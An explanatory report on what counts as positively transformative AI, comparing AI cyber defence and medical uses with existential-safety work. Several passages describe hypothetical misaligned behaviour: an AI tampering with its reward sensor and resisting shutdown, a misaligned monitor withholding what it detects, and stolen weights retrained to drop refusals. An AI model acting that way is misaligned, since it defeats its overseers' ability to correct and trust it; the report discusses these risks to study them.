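# Positively transformative AI: which beneficial uses count, and how they bear on existential risk

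## What do "transformative", "beneficial" and "existential safety" mean?

"Positively transformative AI" means, roughly, artificial intelligence that changes human life about as much as the industrial revolution did, and for the better. People who hope for such a change often point to existing uses of AI, such as protecting computer networks or searching for drugs. Separate research is meant to prevent advanced AI from killing everyone or permanently escaping human control. Both efforts are called "making AI go well", and two cases from early 2026 show how different that work can be.

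In mid-December 2025, an AI system from the security company AISLE began reading the code of OpenEMR, a free program for keeping medical records. More than 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, for over 200 million patients. AISLE (2026) announced in April that the system had found 38 flaws that received entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. One of the worst was in the feature that sorts a list of patients. OpenEMR copied the requested sort order into a database command without checking it, so anyone with valid access to that feature could have inserted their own command and read stored password data. AISLE's system proposed a repair for each of the 38 flaws. It wrote the patch for a similar flaw in the immunisation record search page by itself, and in other cases OpenEMR's maintainers adapted its proposals. OpenEMR released most of the repairs on 11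 February 2026, about four weeks after the first reports.

AISLE compares the 38 flaws it found in OpenEMR with the 23 that a human team reported in 2018 after a long audit. The comparison is loose because OpenEMR's code changed over the eight years in between and the company is describing its own product. But SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* also reports that patches exist for all 38 flaws.

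Nine days after OpenEMR shipped most of those repairs, the British government announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI "safe, secure and under control". The project has about £27 million to give, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the research is needed because, without progress in it, increasingly powerful models could act in ways that people find hard to anticipate or control. These grants don't make any patient's records safer. If the research works, its main benefit will be to prevent disasters, and nobody will be able to count prevented disasters the way AISLE counts flaws.

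The same phrase is used for both because each tries to bring the future with AI closer to one that people would choose. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, urges readers to address the risks and "broadly make the future of AI go well", and it lists enormous benefits beside dangers that could end humanity. The British announcement links the two even more closely. It presents alignment research as a way to build public trust, so that more people adopt AI and hospitals get through medical scans faster. That may well be true, but such a broad phrase doesn't help someone who wants to know whether repairing medical software makes human extinction less likely. The narrower terms are better for that question.

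### Where "transformative AI" came from

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in its present sense while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. To decide how much a funder should care about AI, he asked whether progress in AI could compare with the most significant developments in history, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) therefore defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

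Karnofsky defines "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, while most of the rival terms describe what a machine can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence" is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is usually a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. An AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments would count as transformative if it sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it were useless at most other things people do.

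Karnofsky knew this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed version that AI could meet in several ways. AI would count if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size. It would also count if it could do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, in 2016, for about what it costs to employ people. So would a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if it became the main driver of such a transition.

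Part of this detailed version depends on AI's abilities rather than its effects. An AI that could do most jobs would satisfy the test about jobs even if employers, unions and lawmakers kept it out of nearly every workplace and daily life barely changed. Karnofsky accepted that neither version strictly implies the other, though he expected anything that met the detailed one to meet the rough one too. The rough version is more useful for discussing benefits, because people gain or lose from what AI actually changes.

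Three years later, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019) that most people who met the definition had misunderstood it. He attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which sounds like Karnofsky's definition but typically refers to a far smaller change. To show the scale he meant, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It also far exceeded the changes from the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions, which usually refer to electricity with mass production and then to computers. An AI that changed the world only as much as computers have so far would therefore fall well short of the definition.

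Muehlhauser added that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, although most of them had not arrived yet. AI developments might likewise settle the future decades before the effects are visible in a chart. It is sensible for a grantmaker to allow for this, but it makes "transformative" hard to apply to any system while people are still arguing about that system. Open Philanthropy forecast at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, a forecast Muehlhauser called very contentious.

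### What "positively" adds

Karnofsky's definition does not require the transition to be good. His own list of routes to it includes surveillance and autonomous weapons. If a war between automated armies ended industrial civilisation, the AI behind those armies would be transformative, and so would an AI that helped someone design an equally destructive plague.

The definition of "transformative" takes only the size of the change from the industrial revolution and leaves open whether the change is good or bad. Muehlhauser's charts can mislead readers into equating transformation with improvement, because they track well-being, which rises after the industrial revolution. *Transformative AI*, an entry by plex, Yaakov T and Worley in the wiki of a discussion site for alignment researchers, traces effects on the global economy, state power and international security, any of which could go badly.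 The Future of Life Institute, which published *Our Position on AI* (2024), describes its mission as steering transformative technology towards benefit and away from extreme risks, which suggests that such technology could lead to either.

Karnofsky argued in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, about whether AI's effects would be good or bad. He expected the consequences of AI progress to be mostly positive, such as more accurate diagnosis, fewer traffic accidents and faster science, but he also thought that misuse or a major accident could cause a global catastrophe. His former employer, Coefficient Giving, still holds that view. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the page for its current fund on the subject, describes better health and unprecedented prosperity if people handle AI well, and possible danger to civilisation if they handle it badly.

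"Positively transformative AI" is not an established term, and researchers have no agreed definition of it. The nearest published wording may be in *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, which compares AI's possible impact with the industrial and agricultural revolutions and finds possibilities "for good or ill". This report's working definition is AI whose use brings a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution and leaves people better off, after accounting for its harms.

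The word "use" matters in that sentence because a repair protects nobody until it is installed, and hospitals are slow to install repairs. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, a programme outline from the US government's agency for ambitious health research, says that patching health care technology at scale can take more than a year. The programme aims to automate that work, and ARPA-H has committed up to $43 million to the teams involved.

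Subtracting the harms is hard. Karnofsky gave the example of automation, which could make the world richer while widening inequality and leaving many people with worse jobs. Whether people would then be "better off" depends on how one weighs gains to some against losses to others, and the working definition does not settle this. It also does not specify how to count harms that might never happen. Suppose an AI cures a dozen major diseases but also carries a one-in-fifty chance of killing everyone. Many people would refuse that risk in advance, even though the change would look plainly good in hindsight if humanity survived. Much of the disagreement about beneficial uses of AI comes from this difference between judging results that have already happened and judging risks that still lie ahead.

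AISLE's work on OpenEMR was a beneficial application, meaning a use of AI aimed at a particular social problem. Its 38 repairs to one program are clearly not a transformation on their own, and whether such applications ever add up to one is a separate question.

### The vocabulary of risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone and crush all opposition forever would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. Even an enormous disaster is not existential if humanity recovers from it, as Europe did from the Black Death.

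Existential-safety work is work done mainly to lower existential risk from AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes the early ideas as speculation without a formal framework or observations, and says formal work began in the 2000s, when researchers started using decision theory to reason about AI systems. The Alignment Project belongs to this tradition, though its backers also want the commercial benefits of AI that people can trust. Distinguishing existential-safety work exactly from beneficial applications takes more careful argument than a definition can supply.

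Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use AI as a tool. It is already happening: Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that Google's researchers caught APT45, a North Korean military hacking group, using AI to test and validate thousands of exploits, which are methods of breaking in through a software flaw. Most misuse is far from existential, but Karnofsky worried that AI might speed up the development of some far more powerful technology, and that the wrong people would get hold of it.

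Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Karnofsky used a system that DeepMind had trained to play Atari games to illustrate why this is difficult. The system learns by trial and error to maximise a number called its "reward", here the game score. It can only press the game's buttons, so it must play well to get a high reward. A much more capable system that learned in the same way but could act outside the game might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, so that the sensor always shows the maximum. This would correctly solve the mathematical problem its designers set, but would be nothing like what they wanted.

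The same example also illustrates loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Once the system has altered its sensor, its reward stays high only as long as nobody changes the sensor back, and resisting shutdown helps prevent that. In 2016 Karnofsky did not think a globally catastrophic accident of this kind was very likely, and he thought the idea made sense only for certain kinds of AI. He also found that the people he talked to disagreed enormously about the size of the danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats loss of control as a separate category from cyber attacks and divides it into sudden and gradual forms.

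Misuse is also a separate problem from misalignment, since a hacking tool that does exactly what a criminal tells it to is aligned with its user.

A dual-use capability serves both protection and attack, and finding flaws in software is the standard example. Epic, the company behind the MyChart patient portal, stopped most of its product development for about six weeks after an AI model found weaknesses in its systems. SC Media's *Epic pauses product development amid cybersecurity concerns* reports that some configurations could have let outsiders read patients' data without leaving a trace in the logs. Epic learned this in time to act on it, but a thief could have used the same search to find the weaknesses and steal data. American officials fear such attacks on hospitals, banks and energy networks, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White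 House says*.

### What AI can do as of December 2026

None of these uses is speculative. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced in October 2026, finds critical software flaws, confirms they are real and patches them without human help. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that it found a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide that earlier leading models had missed. Google is giving the version without cyber safeguards only to trusted defenders and its own teams. Such restrictions help only for a limited time. Britain's AI Security Institute tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that recent ones match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

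Attackers have sped up too. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), former White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel estimates that the first demonstration of an attack on a new flaw used to take a month or two and now takes hours or days. In November 2026, the CVE list gained more than 100 new entries for OpenEMR. *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) reports that hackers began exploiting flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. The security firm VulnCheck saw the attacks on its decoy systems. Patches already existed, and VulnCheck could not say for certain whether people or AI had built the attackers' tools.

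## Which uses of AI count as positively transformative?

Most hoped-for uses of AI would change more than AISLE's repairs to OpenEMR, which made patients' records safer, but less than the industrial revolution, which changed nearly everything about how people live. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) divided that range into three levels because people were using "transformative" for anything from changes in finance to a second industrial revolution.

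### Three levels of change

Every level requires change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity is an example because abolishing it today would probably kill a great many people. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life the change reaches) and extremity (how large the change is for its time).

Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed how great powers confront each other but had much less effect on the rest of life. At the middle level, AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and raises productivity throughout the economy. Radically transformative AI also shifts the long-run measures of human progress and well-being, or reverses trends that people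 had thought permanent. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have had comparable effects.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call their middle level simply "transformative AI", but Karnofsky's transformative AI and this report's working definition both correspond to their top level.

Placing cyber defence and medicine on this scale takes judgement. Cyber defence looks narrow at best. A patch can fix one flaw for good, but programmers keep writing code with new flaws that attackers look for. To reach even the lowest level, AI would have to change that contest permanently, perhaps by making common flaws so easy to rule out that nobody releases software without doing so. The effects would spread widely, since hospitals, banks and power grids all run on software. But the benefit would mostly be preventing harm, and it is hard to see how that alone could raise health or incomes as much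 as industrialisation did.

Using AI against disease could be more transformative. One new drug for a rare illness is below all three levels, but an AI that made most infections, cancers and dementias curable could reach the top one. Physical health is one of the measures Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone have in mind, and if people lived decades longer, work, pensions and families would all have to change too.

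They define their levels by potential impact, so a system could qualify before anyone has used it. That suits people who want to prepare early, but it overcounts benefits, because patients and computer users gain nothing when a capability first exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates that date from two others that forecasters often confuse with it: when widely used products include the capability, and when it measurably affects things like productivity or national security.

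### What would make the change good?

Like Karnofsky's definition, the three levels don't specify whether the change is good. In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, written in 2019 after two days of discussions, Edward Parson and five colleagues ask what would make it good. They define progress as greater liberty, agency and equality. They complain that talk of huge benefits from AI tends to be superficial and often rests on speculative gains in a single area such as medical care.

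The industrial revolution shows that a technology can make a society much richer while most people lose power. When modern markets were emerging, many people expected them to make society more equal as well as freer. For a short time they did, but then the technologies of the period favoured very large firms, and capital became concentrated in a few hands. Governments and labour unions later restored some of the balance.

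Parson and colleagues think that to avoid a repeat, AI systems would have to serve the people who use them, even when that costs the companies that build them. An AI assistant that bargains over a purchase should get the buyer a good deal, regardless of what its maker could earn from the seller. The systems should also treat their goals as provisional and ask for guidance when they are unsure, because people disagree about values and are often unclear about their own. People would have to keep monitoring and adjusting the systems, and no system should permanently end human control over decisions in any area of life.

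The economic conditions may be harder to meet. Systems like these would make less money for investors, so it isn't obvious who would pay for them. Parson and colleagues cite OpenAI, which adopted a for-profit form because it could not raise enough capital as a non-profit. Established companies could also offer attractive rival systems at a loss until the newcomers failed. Parson and colleagues expect much larger commercial, political and strategic projects to overwhelm small "AI for good" efforts. They admit their proposals are speculative, but their complaint about single areas applies directly to cyber defence and medicine. A hospital could have excellent security and new drugs even if a few companies controlled everything important in society.

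Other writers argue that hardly anyone has described a good outcome in enough detail to aim for it. In one essay, the bloggers Rudolf and Florence observe that hopes for AI shrank as the technology came closer. The founders of the AI safety movement talked about colonising the universe. Their successors concentrate on avoiding extinction or on practical machine learning, and those who work on policy avoid anything that sounds like science fiction. Rudolf and Florence's own hopes include cheap negotiation between people and between countries, a personal tutor for everyone, and eventually cures for every cause of death. When the essay appeared on the discussion site LessWrong as *positive visions for ai*, a commenter still found it too timid. One of the two bloggers explained there that they had listed few concrete outcomes largely because doing so is hard.

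William MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he had no clue what a good society with trillions of AI beings would look like and called the current vision "just a void". In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he suggests aiming first for "viatopia", his name for a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to become nearly as good as possible, even if nobody can say in advance what that would look like. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes more specific actions, such as preventing autocracy after AGI arrives, and warns that some of its ideas might conflict with reducing existential risk. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* finds plenty of detailed discussion about building and aligning AI but little about preparing society to absorb it.

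Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo make the most practical proposal in The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*. They argue that "beneficial AI" stays vague until someone measures whether people's lives improve. They would measure what a model can do, how it behaves, how people use it and how it affects them. To test whether an AI tutor supports its students' autonomy, for example, a developer could check whether it asks questions instead of just giving answers, then survey the students on whether they feel more capable. Lehman and Ngo recognize that such measures can backfire. A happiness score that ignored autonomy could encourage AI that makes people content by taking away their choices.

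This approach would change how people report on cyber defence and medicine. The number of flaws patched or drug candidates found measures an AI's output, whereas the benefits would be fewer operations cancelled because of cyberattacks and more years of healthy life.

### Six tests

These sources suggest six questions about any proposed use of AI. The question of scale comes from Karnofsky and from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, and the question of who gains comes from Parson and colleagues. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) supplies the questions of persistence and counterfactual effect. This report adds the questions of net benefit and the limiting step, drawing on published arguments for both.

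| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Scale | Would the change be comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution? |
| Net benefit | Are people still better off after subtracting misuse and other harms? |
| Counterfactual effect | How much of the benefit would have come anyway? |
| Who gains | Do the benefits reach most people, or mainly those who own the technology? |
| Persistence | How long does the benefit last? |
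| Limiting step | Does AI speed up the step that holds back the result? |

Only scale and net benefit follow directly from the working definition. The other tests help judge how good a change would be and how much a particular project adds to it.

MacAskill and colleagues give a formula for the value that an action adds by bringing about some feature of the world, such as the availability of a drug:

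change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Persistence is how long the feature lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the action, and significance is the average value per year during the extra time. Suppose AI helps find a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year until a better one replaces it after 20 years. Without AI, chemists would have found the same drug five years later, and the better one would have arrived on the same date. Persistence is then 20 years, contingency is 5/20 and significance is 10,000 lives a year, so AI's contribution is 50,000 of the 200,000 lives the drug saves.

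An irreversible change is valuable only when the change itself is good. A surveillance state that nobody could overthrow would meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's irreversibility requirement just as well as a cure for a disease would.

The economist Charles Jones gives a reason to expect some of AI's harms to arrive before most of its gains, which matters for judging net benefit. Production depends on many tasks that all have to go right, so the tasks AI can't yet do hold back growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks "weak links" and argues that AI must automate the vast majority of them before growth accelerates. An attacker, however, only has to break one link. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering but mediocre at everything else might add fairly little to growth, yet it could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.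 The argument doesn't show how often attackers will succeed, but it does mean that any assessment of a dual-use capability has to count its harmful uses as well as its protective ones.

### The step that limits the outcome

The same idea of weak links explains why a spectacular advance in one task may barely change the final result. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which they use to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up:

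overall speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to reach patients, and AI makes three years of that work ten times faster. Then p is 0.3 and s is 10, so the overall speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37. The three years shrink to 0.3 but the other seven don't change, so patients still wait 7.3 years. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real drugs.

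Even an infinitely fast AI could not bring the total below seven years if it worked only on that part. Doubling the speed of the other seven years of work would achieve more, cutting the total to 6.5 years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same limit to work that people do with AI agents, where the human thinking that a new problem requires limits the gain. In another illustrative example, from chip design in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), AI becomes 20 times faster at writing candidate designs, but the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1.235 because that writing takes only a fifth of the total time.

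In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) used a similar calculation for medical research. Their hypothetical project takes 36 months, with 24 for mental work such as planning and writing and 12 for laboratory work. The laboratory work includes three months of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth. If AI doubled the speed of everything except the waiting, the project would take 19.5 months. If AI made the mental work 100 times faster and the laboratory work other than waiting 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, three of them spent waiting.

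Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about these figures. Seven thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for carrying out experiments. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. The sample is very small, and the researchers were judging AI that did not exist yet, but they had all led projects of this kind from start to finish.

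AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the usual real-world example of a fast step inside a slow process. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) points out that it speeds up only one part of drug discovery, which is still held back by toxicity, clinical testing and regulatory approval. AI may help with some of those steps too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using it to search health records for suitable trial participants, since recruitment delays many trials. The paper predicts that mathematics and other formal subjects will speed up first, because computers can check proofs easily.

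The same test favours ARPA-H's programme to automate patching in hospitals over another tool for finding security flaws, because hospitals are slow to install patches and this step takes longer than finding the flaws.

The formula has limits too, because it assumes that steps follow one another and that the amount of work stays fixed, while real laboratories run many projects at once. An AI that rejected bad drug candidates early might give patients more working drugs even if each one took just as long to test. The share of work that AI speeds up can also grow, so a small speed-up today need not stay small. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's main scenarios, largely because its author expects automation to come sooner.

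### Is this work a step toward positively transformative AI?

People who call cyber defence and medicine steps toward a better future with AI rarely spell out the argument. It can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Applying AI to cyber threats and disease brings benefits that people would otherwise get later or not at all.
2. These benefits outweigh the harms, including misuse of the same abilities.
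3. Bringing about these benefits moves society closer to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution that leaves people better off.

Therefore, applying AI to cyber threats and disease is a step toward positively transformative AI.

The premises about benefits and harms depend on evidence from security and medicine. Premise 3 depends on what "step" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

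A step can be **a part of the total benefit**. Premise 3 is then true only if safer computers and less disease would make up a meaningful share of that total. This is plausible for disease, because a world that had cured most illnesses would have gained much of what people hope for from AI. It is less plausible for cyber defence, which mainly protects benefits that come from elsewhere. This reading also makes the conclusion easy to reach, since almost any good deed adds something to the total, however little.

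Many small benefits might still add up to a transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced a radical transformation alone, and think clusters of technologies were probably responsible. AI could supply such a cluster, since it is a method used in many technologies. But the technologies in those clusters may have mattered because they made one another more useful, and adding up their separate benefits leaves out that effect.

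A step can also be **a cause of later benefits**. On this reading, premise 3 must say that today's work leaves behind tools, data, institutions or public trust that make much larger benefits more likely or bring them sooner. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of OpenAI, plans some work of this kind. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor announced in March 2026 that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas including disease and "AI resilience". Part of the disease programme will help create open health datasets, which researchers could use for many diseases long after the first project ends. The resilience programme starts with children's safety, biosecurity and the safety of AI models, and Taylor does not mention cyber defence.

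The historical evidence for this reading is mixed. Steam power helped start the industrial revolution, but nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to a broader transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore leave open whether smaller transformations lead to larger ones. The counterfactual test applies here too, because a dataset that another laboratory was about to publish would bring later discoveries forward only slightly.

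The weakest meaning is **evidence that benefits are possible**. Premise 3 then has to change from a claim about moving society closer to a claim that success in security or medicine is evidence that AI can bring much larger benefits. Premise 1 can be weaker too, because an AI that finds a drug a week before a human team would have makes very little difference to patients but still shows that it can find drugs. Premise 2 still matters if the evidence is supposed to show that AI can leave people better off overall.

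How much such a success teaches us about larger problems depends on how similar they are to the one that was solved. A security team can usually confirm a software flaw by running the program and seeing it fail. Nobody can check that quickly whether a new way of teaching children gives them better lives, so success at finding flaws is weak evidence about success in education. Evidence also has no effect until someone acts on it. If a health ministry pays for ten more trials because the first one succeeded, the first trial has become a cause of later benefits, and its supporters can name the ministry and the trials that link it to them.

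## How does this work differ from existential-safety work?

A use of AI can improve the future without helping to prevent human extinction. A dementia drug would help patients even if nobody knew how to control advanced AI. Likewise, a reliable way to control advanced AI would not itself cure anyone. The same foundation may fund both kinds of work, but they address different problems and are judged by different criteria. They would also fare very differently if a very capable AI turned out to be misaligned.

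### Targets and tests

Work on beneficial applications uses AI to address social problems, such as improving hospitals, treating disease or increasing harvests, mostly without trying to change the AI itself. Existential-safety work tries to change the AI system, or to influence the companies and governments that decide how to build and release it.

The distinction between safety and existential safety comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which examines 29 directions of technical research for their bearing on human survival. It focuses on extinction, which is only one kind of existential catastrophe, because extinction is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad.

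A lot of work that people call "AI safety" is not existential-safety work, though some of it could become so. Critch and Krueger thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, although a self-driving car could already kill someone. Making such a car safer helps existential safety only if the method still works on far more powerful systems. If the method fails on those systems, it could even make matters worse, because people would have learned to trust it. Problems of fairness and accountability mostly don't endanger lives today, but they could threaten humanity's survival once AI has enough influence over how societies run.

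Google DeepMind instead draws the boundary at "severe harm", meaning harm large enough to damage humanity as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing such harm. A car crash doesn't count as severe, because fatal crashes happen regularly. An existential catastrophe clearly counts, and Shah and colleagues leave it to society to judge the cases in between.

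Besides misuse, they distinguish three causes of harm:

- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI does not realise that its action will do harm, as when it overloads a power line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations and AI systems interact badly, and no single one of them is at fault.

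The plan by Shah and colleagues covers misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes, and they think structural risks need new norms and institutions. The plan is broader than existential-safety work in that it could cover a cyberattack that badly hurt humanity without ending its prospects, but narrower in that it leaves out a gradual loss of human influence that no single developer caused.

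DeepMind also wants to keep AGI's benefits. Shah and colleagues note that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, since an AGI that nobody builds can't hurt anyone. So they try to block a hacker's request while still answering a defender's, and they ask for a careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks wherever a safeguard would hinder good uses. Their plan uses the benefits to limit which safeguards are acceptable, but leaves producing those benefits to others.

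The two kinds of work differ even more in their tests of success than in their targets. Engineers can usually release a new technology in stages, watch for harm and then fix what went wrong. Shah and colleagues recommend this for most AI risks but not for severe ones, where it might be impossible to recover from the first failure. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, when physicists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by calculation.

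The nearest equivalent for AI is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A developer might argue that a model is too weak to do severe harm even if it tried or, for a stronger model, that monitors would catch a harmful action in time. To test the monitors, a red team trains or prompts the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the real attack and sees whether they catch it.

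That is real evidence, but it is weaker than what a medical or farming project can offer. A red team that fails to beat the monitors may not have tried hard enough. The monitors may also be AI systems, and a misaligned monitor could withhold what it detects. Researchers can test whether weather forecasts help farmers by giving forecasts to some villages and not others, then comparing incomes. They can't test whether alignment research protects civilisation in this way, because there is no second civilisation to use as a control group.

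### What would remain if a capable AI were misaligned?

The harm from a misaligned AI depends mostly on how much the AI can do and whether people can still stop it. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developer's wishes is misaligned, but it does not stop vaccines from working.

Critch and Krueger coined the term "prepotent AI" for a system whose release would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that no group of people could halt or reverse even if they all agreed to. Prepotent AI is a special case of Karnofsky's transformative AI. People might still be able to undo the effects of other transformative AI, but with prepotent AI they could at best influence the direction of the change.

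The worst case is a prepotent AI that makes the Earth unsurvivable for humans. Critch and Krueger think an arbitrarily chosen prepotent AI would probably do so, even without hostility. People need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, while machines can operate on the seabed or on Mars, so a large change that suits machines could easily kill people. They don't estimate how much care would be enough to prevent this, but they say that if humanity dies out, it loses the benefits of AI it already has and never gets the rest.

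A simple calculation shows how much this matters for an ordinary project. Suppose a new drug would help patients for 20 years, and that each year carries a chance r of a catastrophe that ends the benefit for good. If any catastrophe comes at the end of a year, then:

expected years of benefit = (1 − (1 − r)^20)/r

The drug would provide an expected 18.2 years of benefit or so if the risk is 1% a year, and 12.8 years if it is 5%.

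Some well-informed people now give figures in that range. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, or roughly 5% a year. He calls these numbers subjective, and other researchers would give much lower ones. Loss of control would not necessarily end every benefit at once, although he writes that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligent AI.

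On these assumptions, cutting the yearly risk from 5% to 4% would add about 1.1 expected years to the drug's useful life. It would do the same for every other benefit that would otherwise last 20 years, which is the main reason to treat existential safety as a separate kind of work. But the calculation also supports developing the drug, because most of its expected benefit remains even at a yearly risk of 5%. If a patient has already had five more good years, a later catastrophe would not take them away.

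### Six activities and the risks they reduce

A risk path is a chain of events that ends in an existential catastrophe. For example, a thief might steal an AI model, use it to design a plague, and release the plague, which spreads before anyone notices. Work cuts the path if it makes one of those events less likely or less damaging.

| Activity | What it acts on | Sign of success | Risk path it cuts |
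|---|---|---|---|
| Securing a hospital | The hospital's computers | Fewer cancelled operations and stolen records | Misuse, but only as a small part of protecting critical systems in general |
| Securing the files that hold an AI model | The AI developer | Nobody copies the files without permission | Misuse by thieves, and escape by a misaligned AI |
| Designing an Alzheimer's drug | A disease | Patients keep their memory for longer | None |
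| Watching wastewater for new pathogens | Outbreaks | Earlier warnings | Misuse of AI to design a pathogen |
| Automating alignment research | AI systems and the methods for training them | Later systems do what people intend | Misalignment and loss of control |
| Improving crop forecasts | Farmers' decisions | Higher incomes and fewer lost crops | None |

The Alzheimer's drug and the crop forecasts are the clearest cases. The OpenAI Foundation pays for both kinds of work. Even if its Alzheimer's programme fully succeeds, a dangerous AI will be as dangerous as before. Local News Matters (2026) reports that some of the programme's money goes to repeated experiments whose data will train AI models to pick out the most promising treatments. The University of California, San Francisco will use AI to analyse patients' blood and other biological markers, with the aim of improving diagnosis and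 making clinical trials more efficient.

The case for the farming programme is strong and unusually easy to test, but it has nothing to do with existential risk. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* describes a plan to get forecasts to 100 million farmers in Asia and East Africa within three years. A farmer who mistakes early rain for the monsoon may plant too soon and lose the crop in the dry spell that follows. Several randomised trials have found that farmers who receive good forecasts change what they plant and when, and the Innovation Commission at the University of Chicago puts the benefit at up to $141 per farmer.

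A risk path is useful only if it is short enough for someone to check each link. Someone could argue that better harvests reduce existential risk because they prevent a famine, which prevents a war, which prevents a government from rushing a dangerous AI into service. A similar argument can be made for almost anything good, so it can't help a funder choose between projects.

**Securing a hospital** is hard to classify because DeepMind's plan includes something very similar. Shah and colleagues list "societal readiness" among their defences against misuse, and their example is using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker with a powerful model still can't do severe harm. Patching one hospital is a small part of that work. It protects the hospital's patients from criminals, but even a terrible attack there would not endanger humanity. A programme that protected most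 of a country's hospitals, power stations and water systems could much more plausibly reduce existential risk from misuse, though the catastrophe it prevented might still be one from which the country would recover.

**Securing a model's files** takes many of the same skills and sometimes the same software, but the stakes depend on what the model can do. A trained AI model consists largely of a huge set of numbers called weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's monitoring or access limits, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Most of DeepMind's other defences against misuse therefore depend on this one. Shah and colleagues want fewer employees to be able to access the weights on their own, and want staff to work through restricted interfaces rather than directly on the files.

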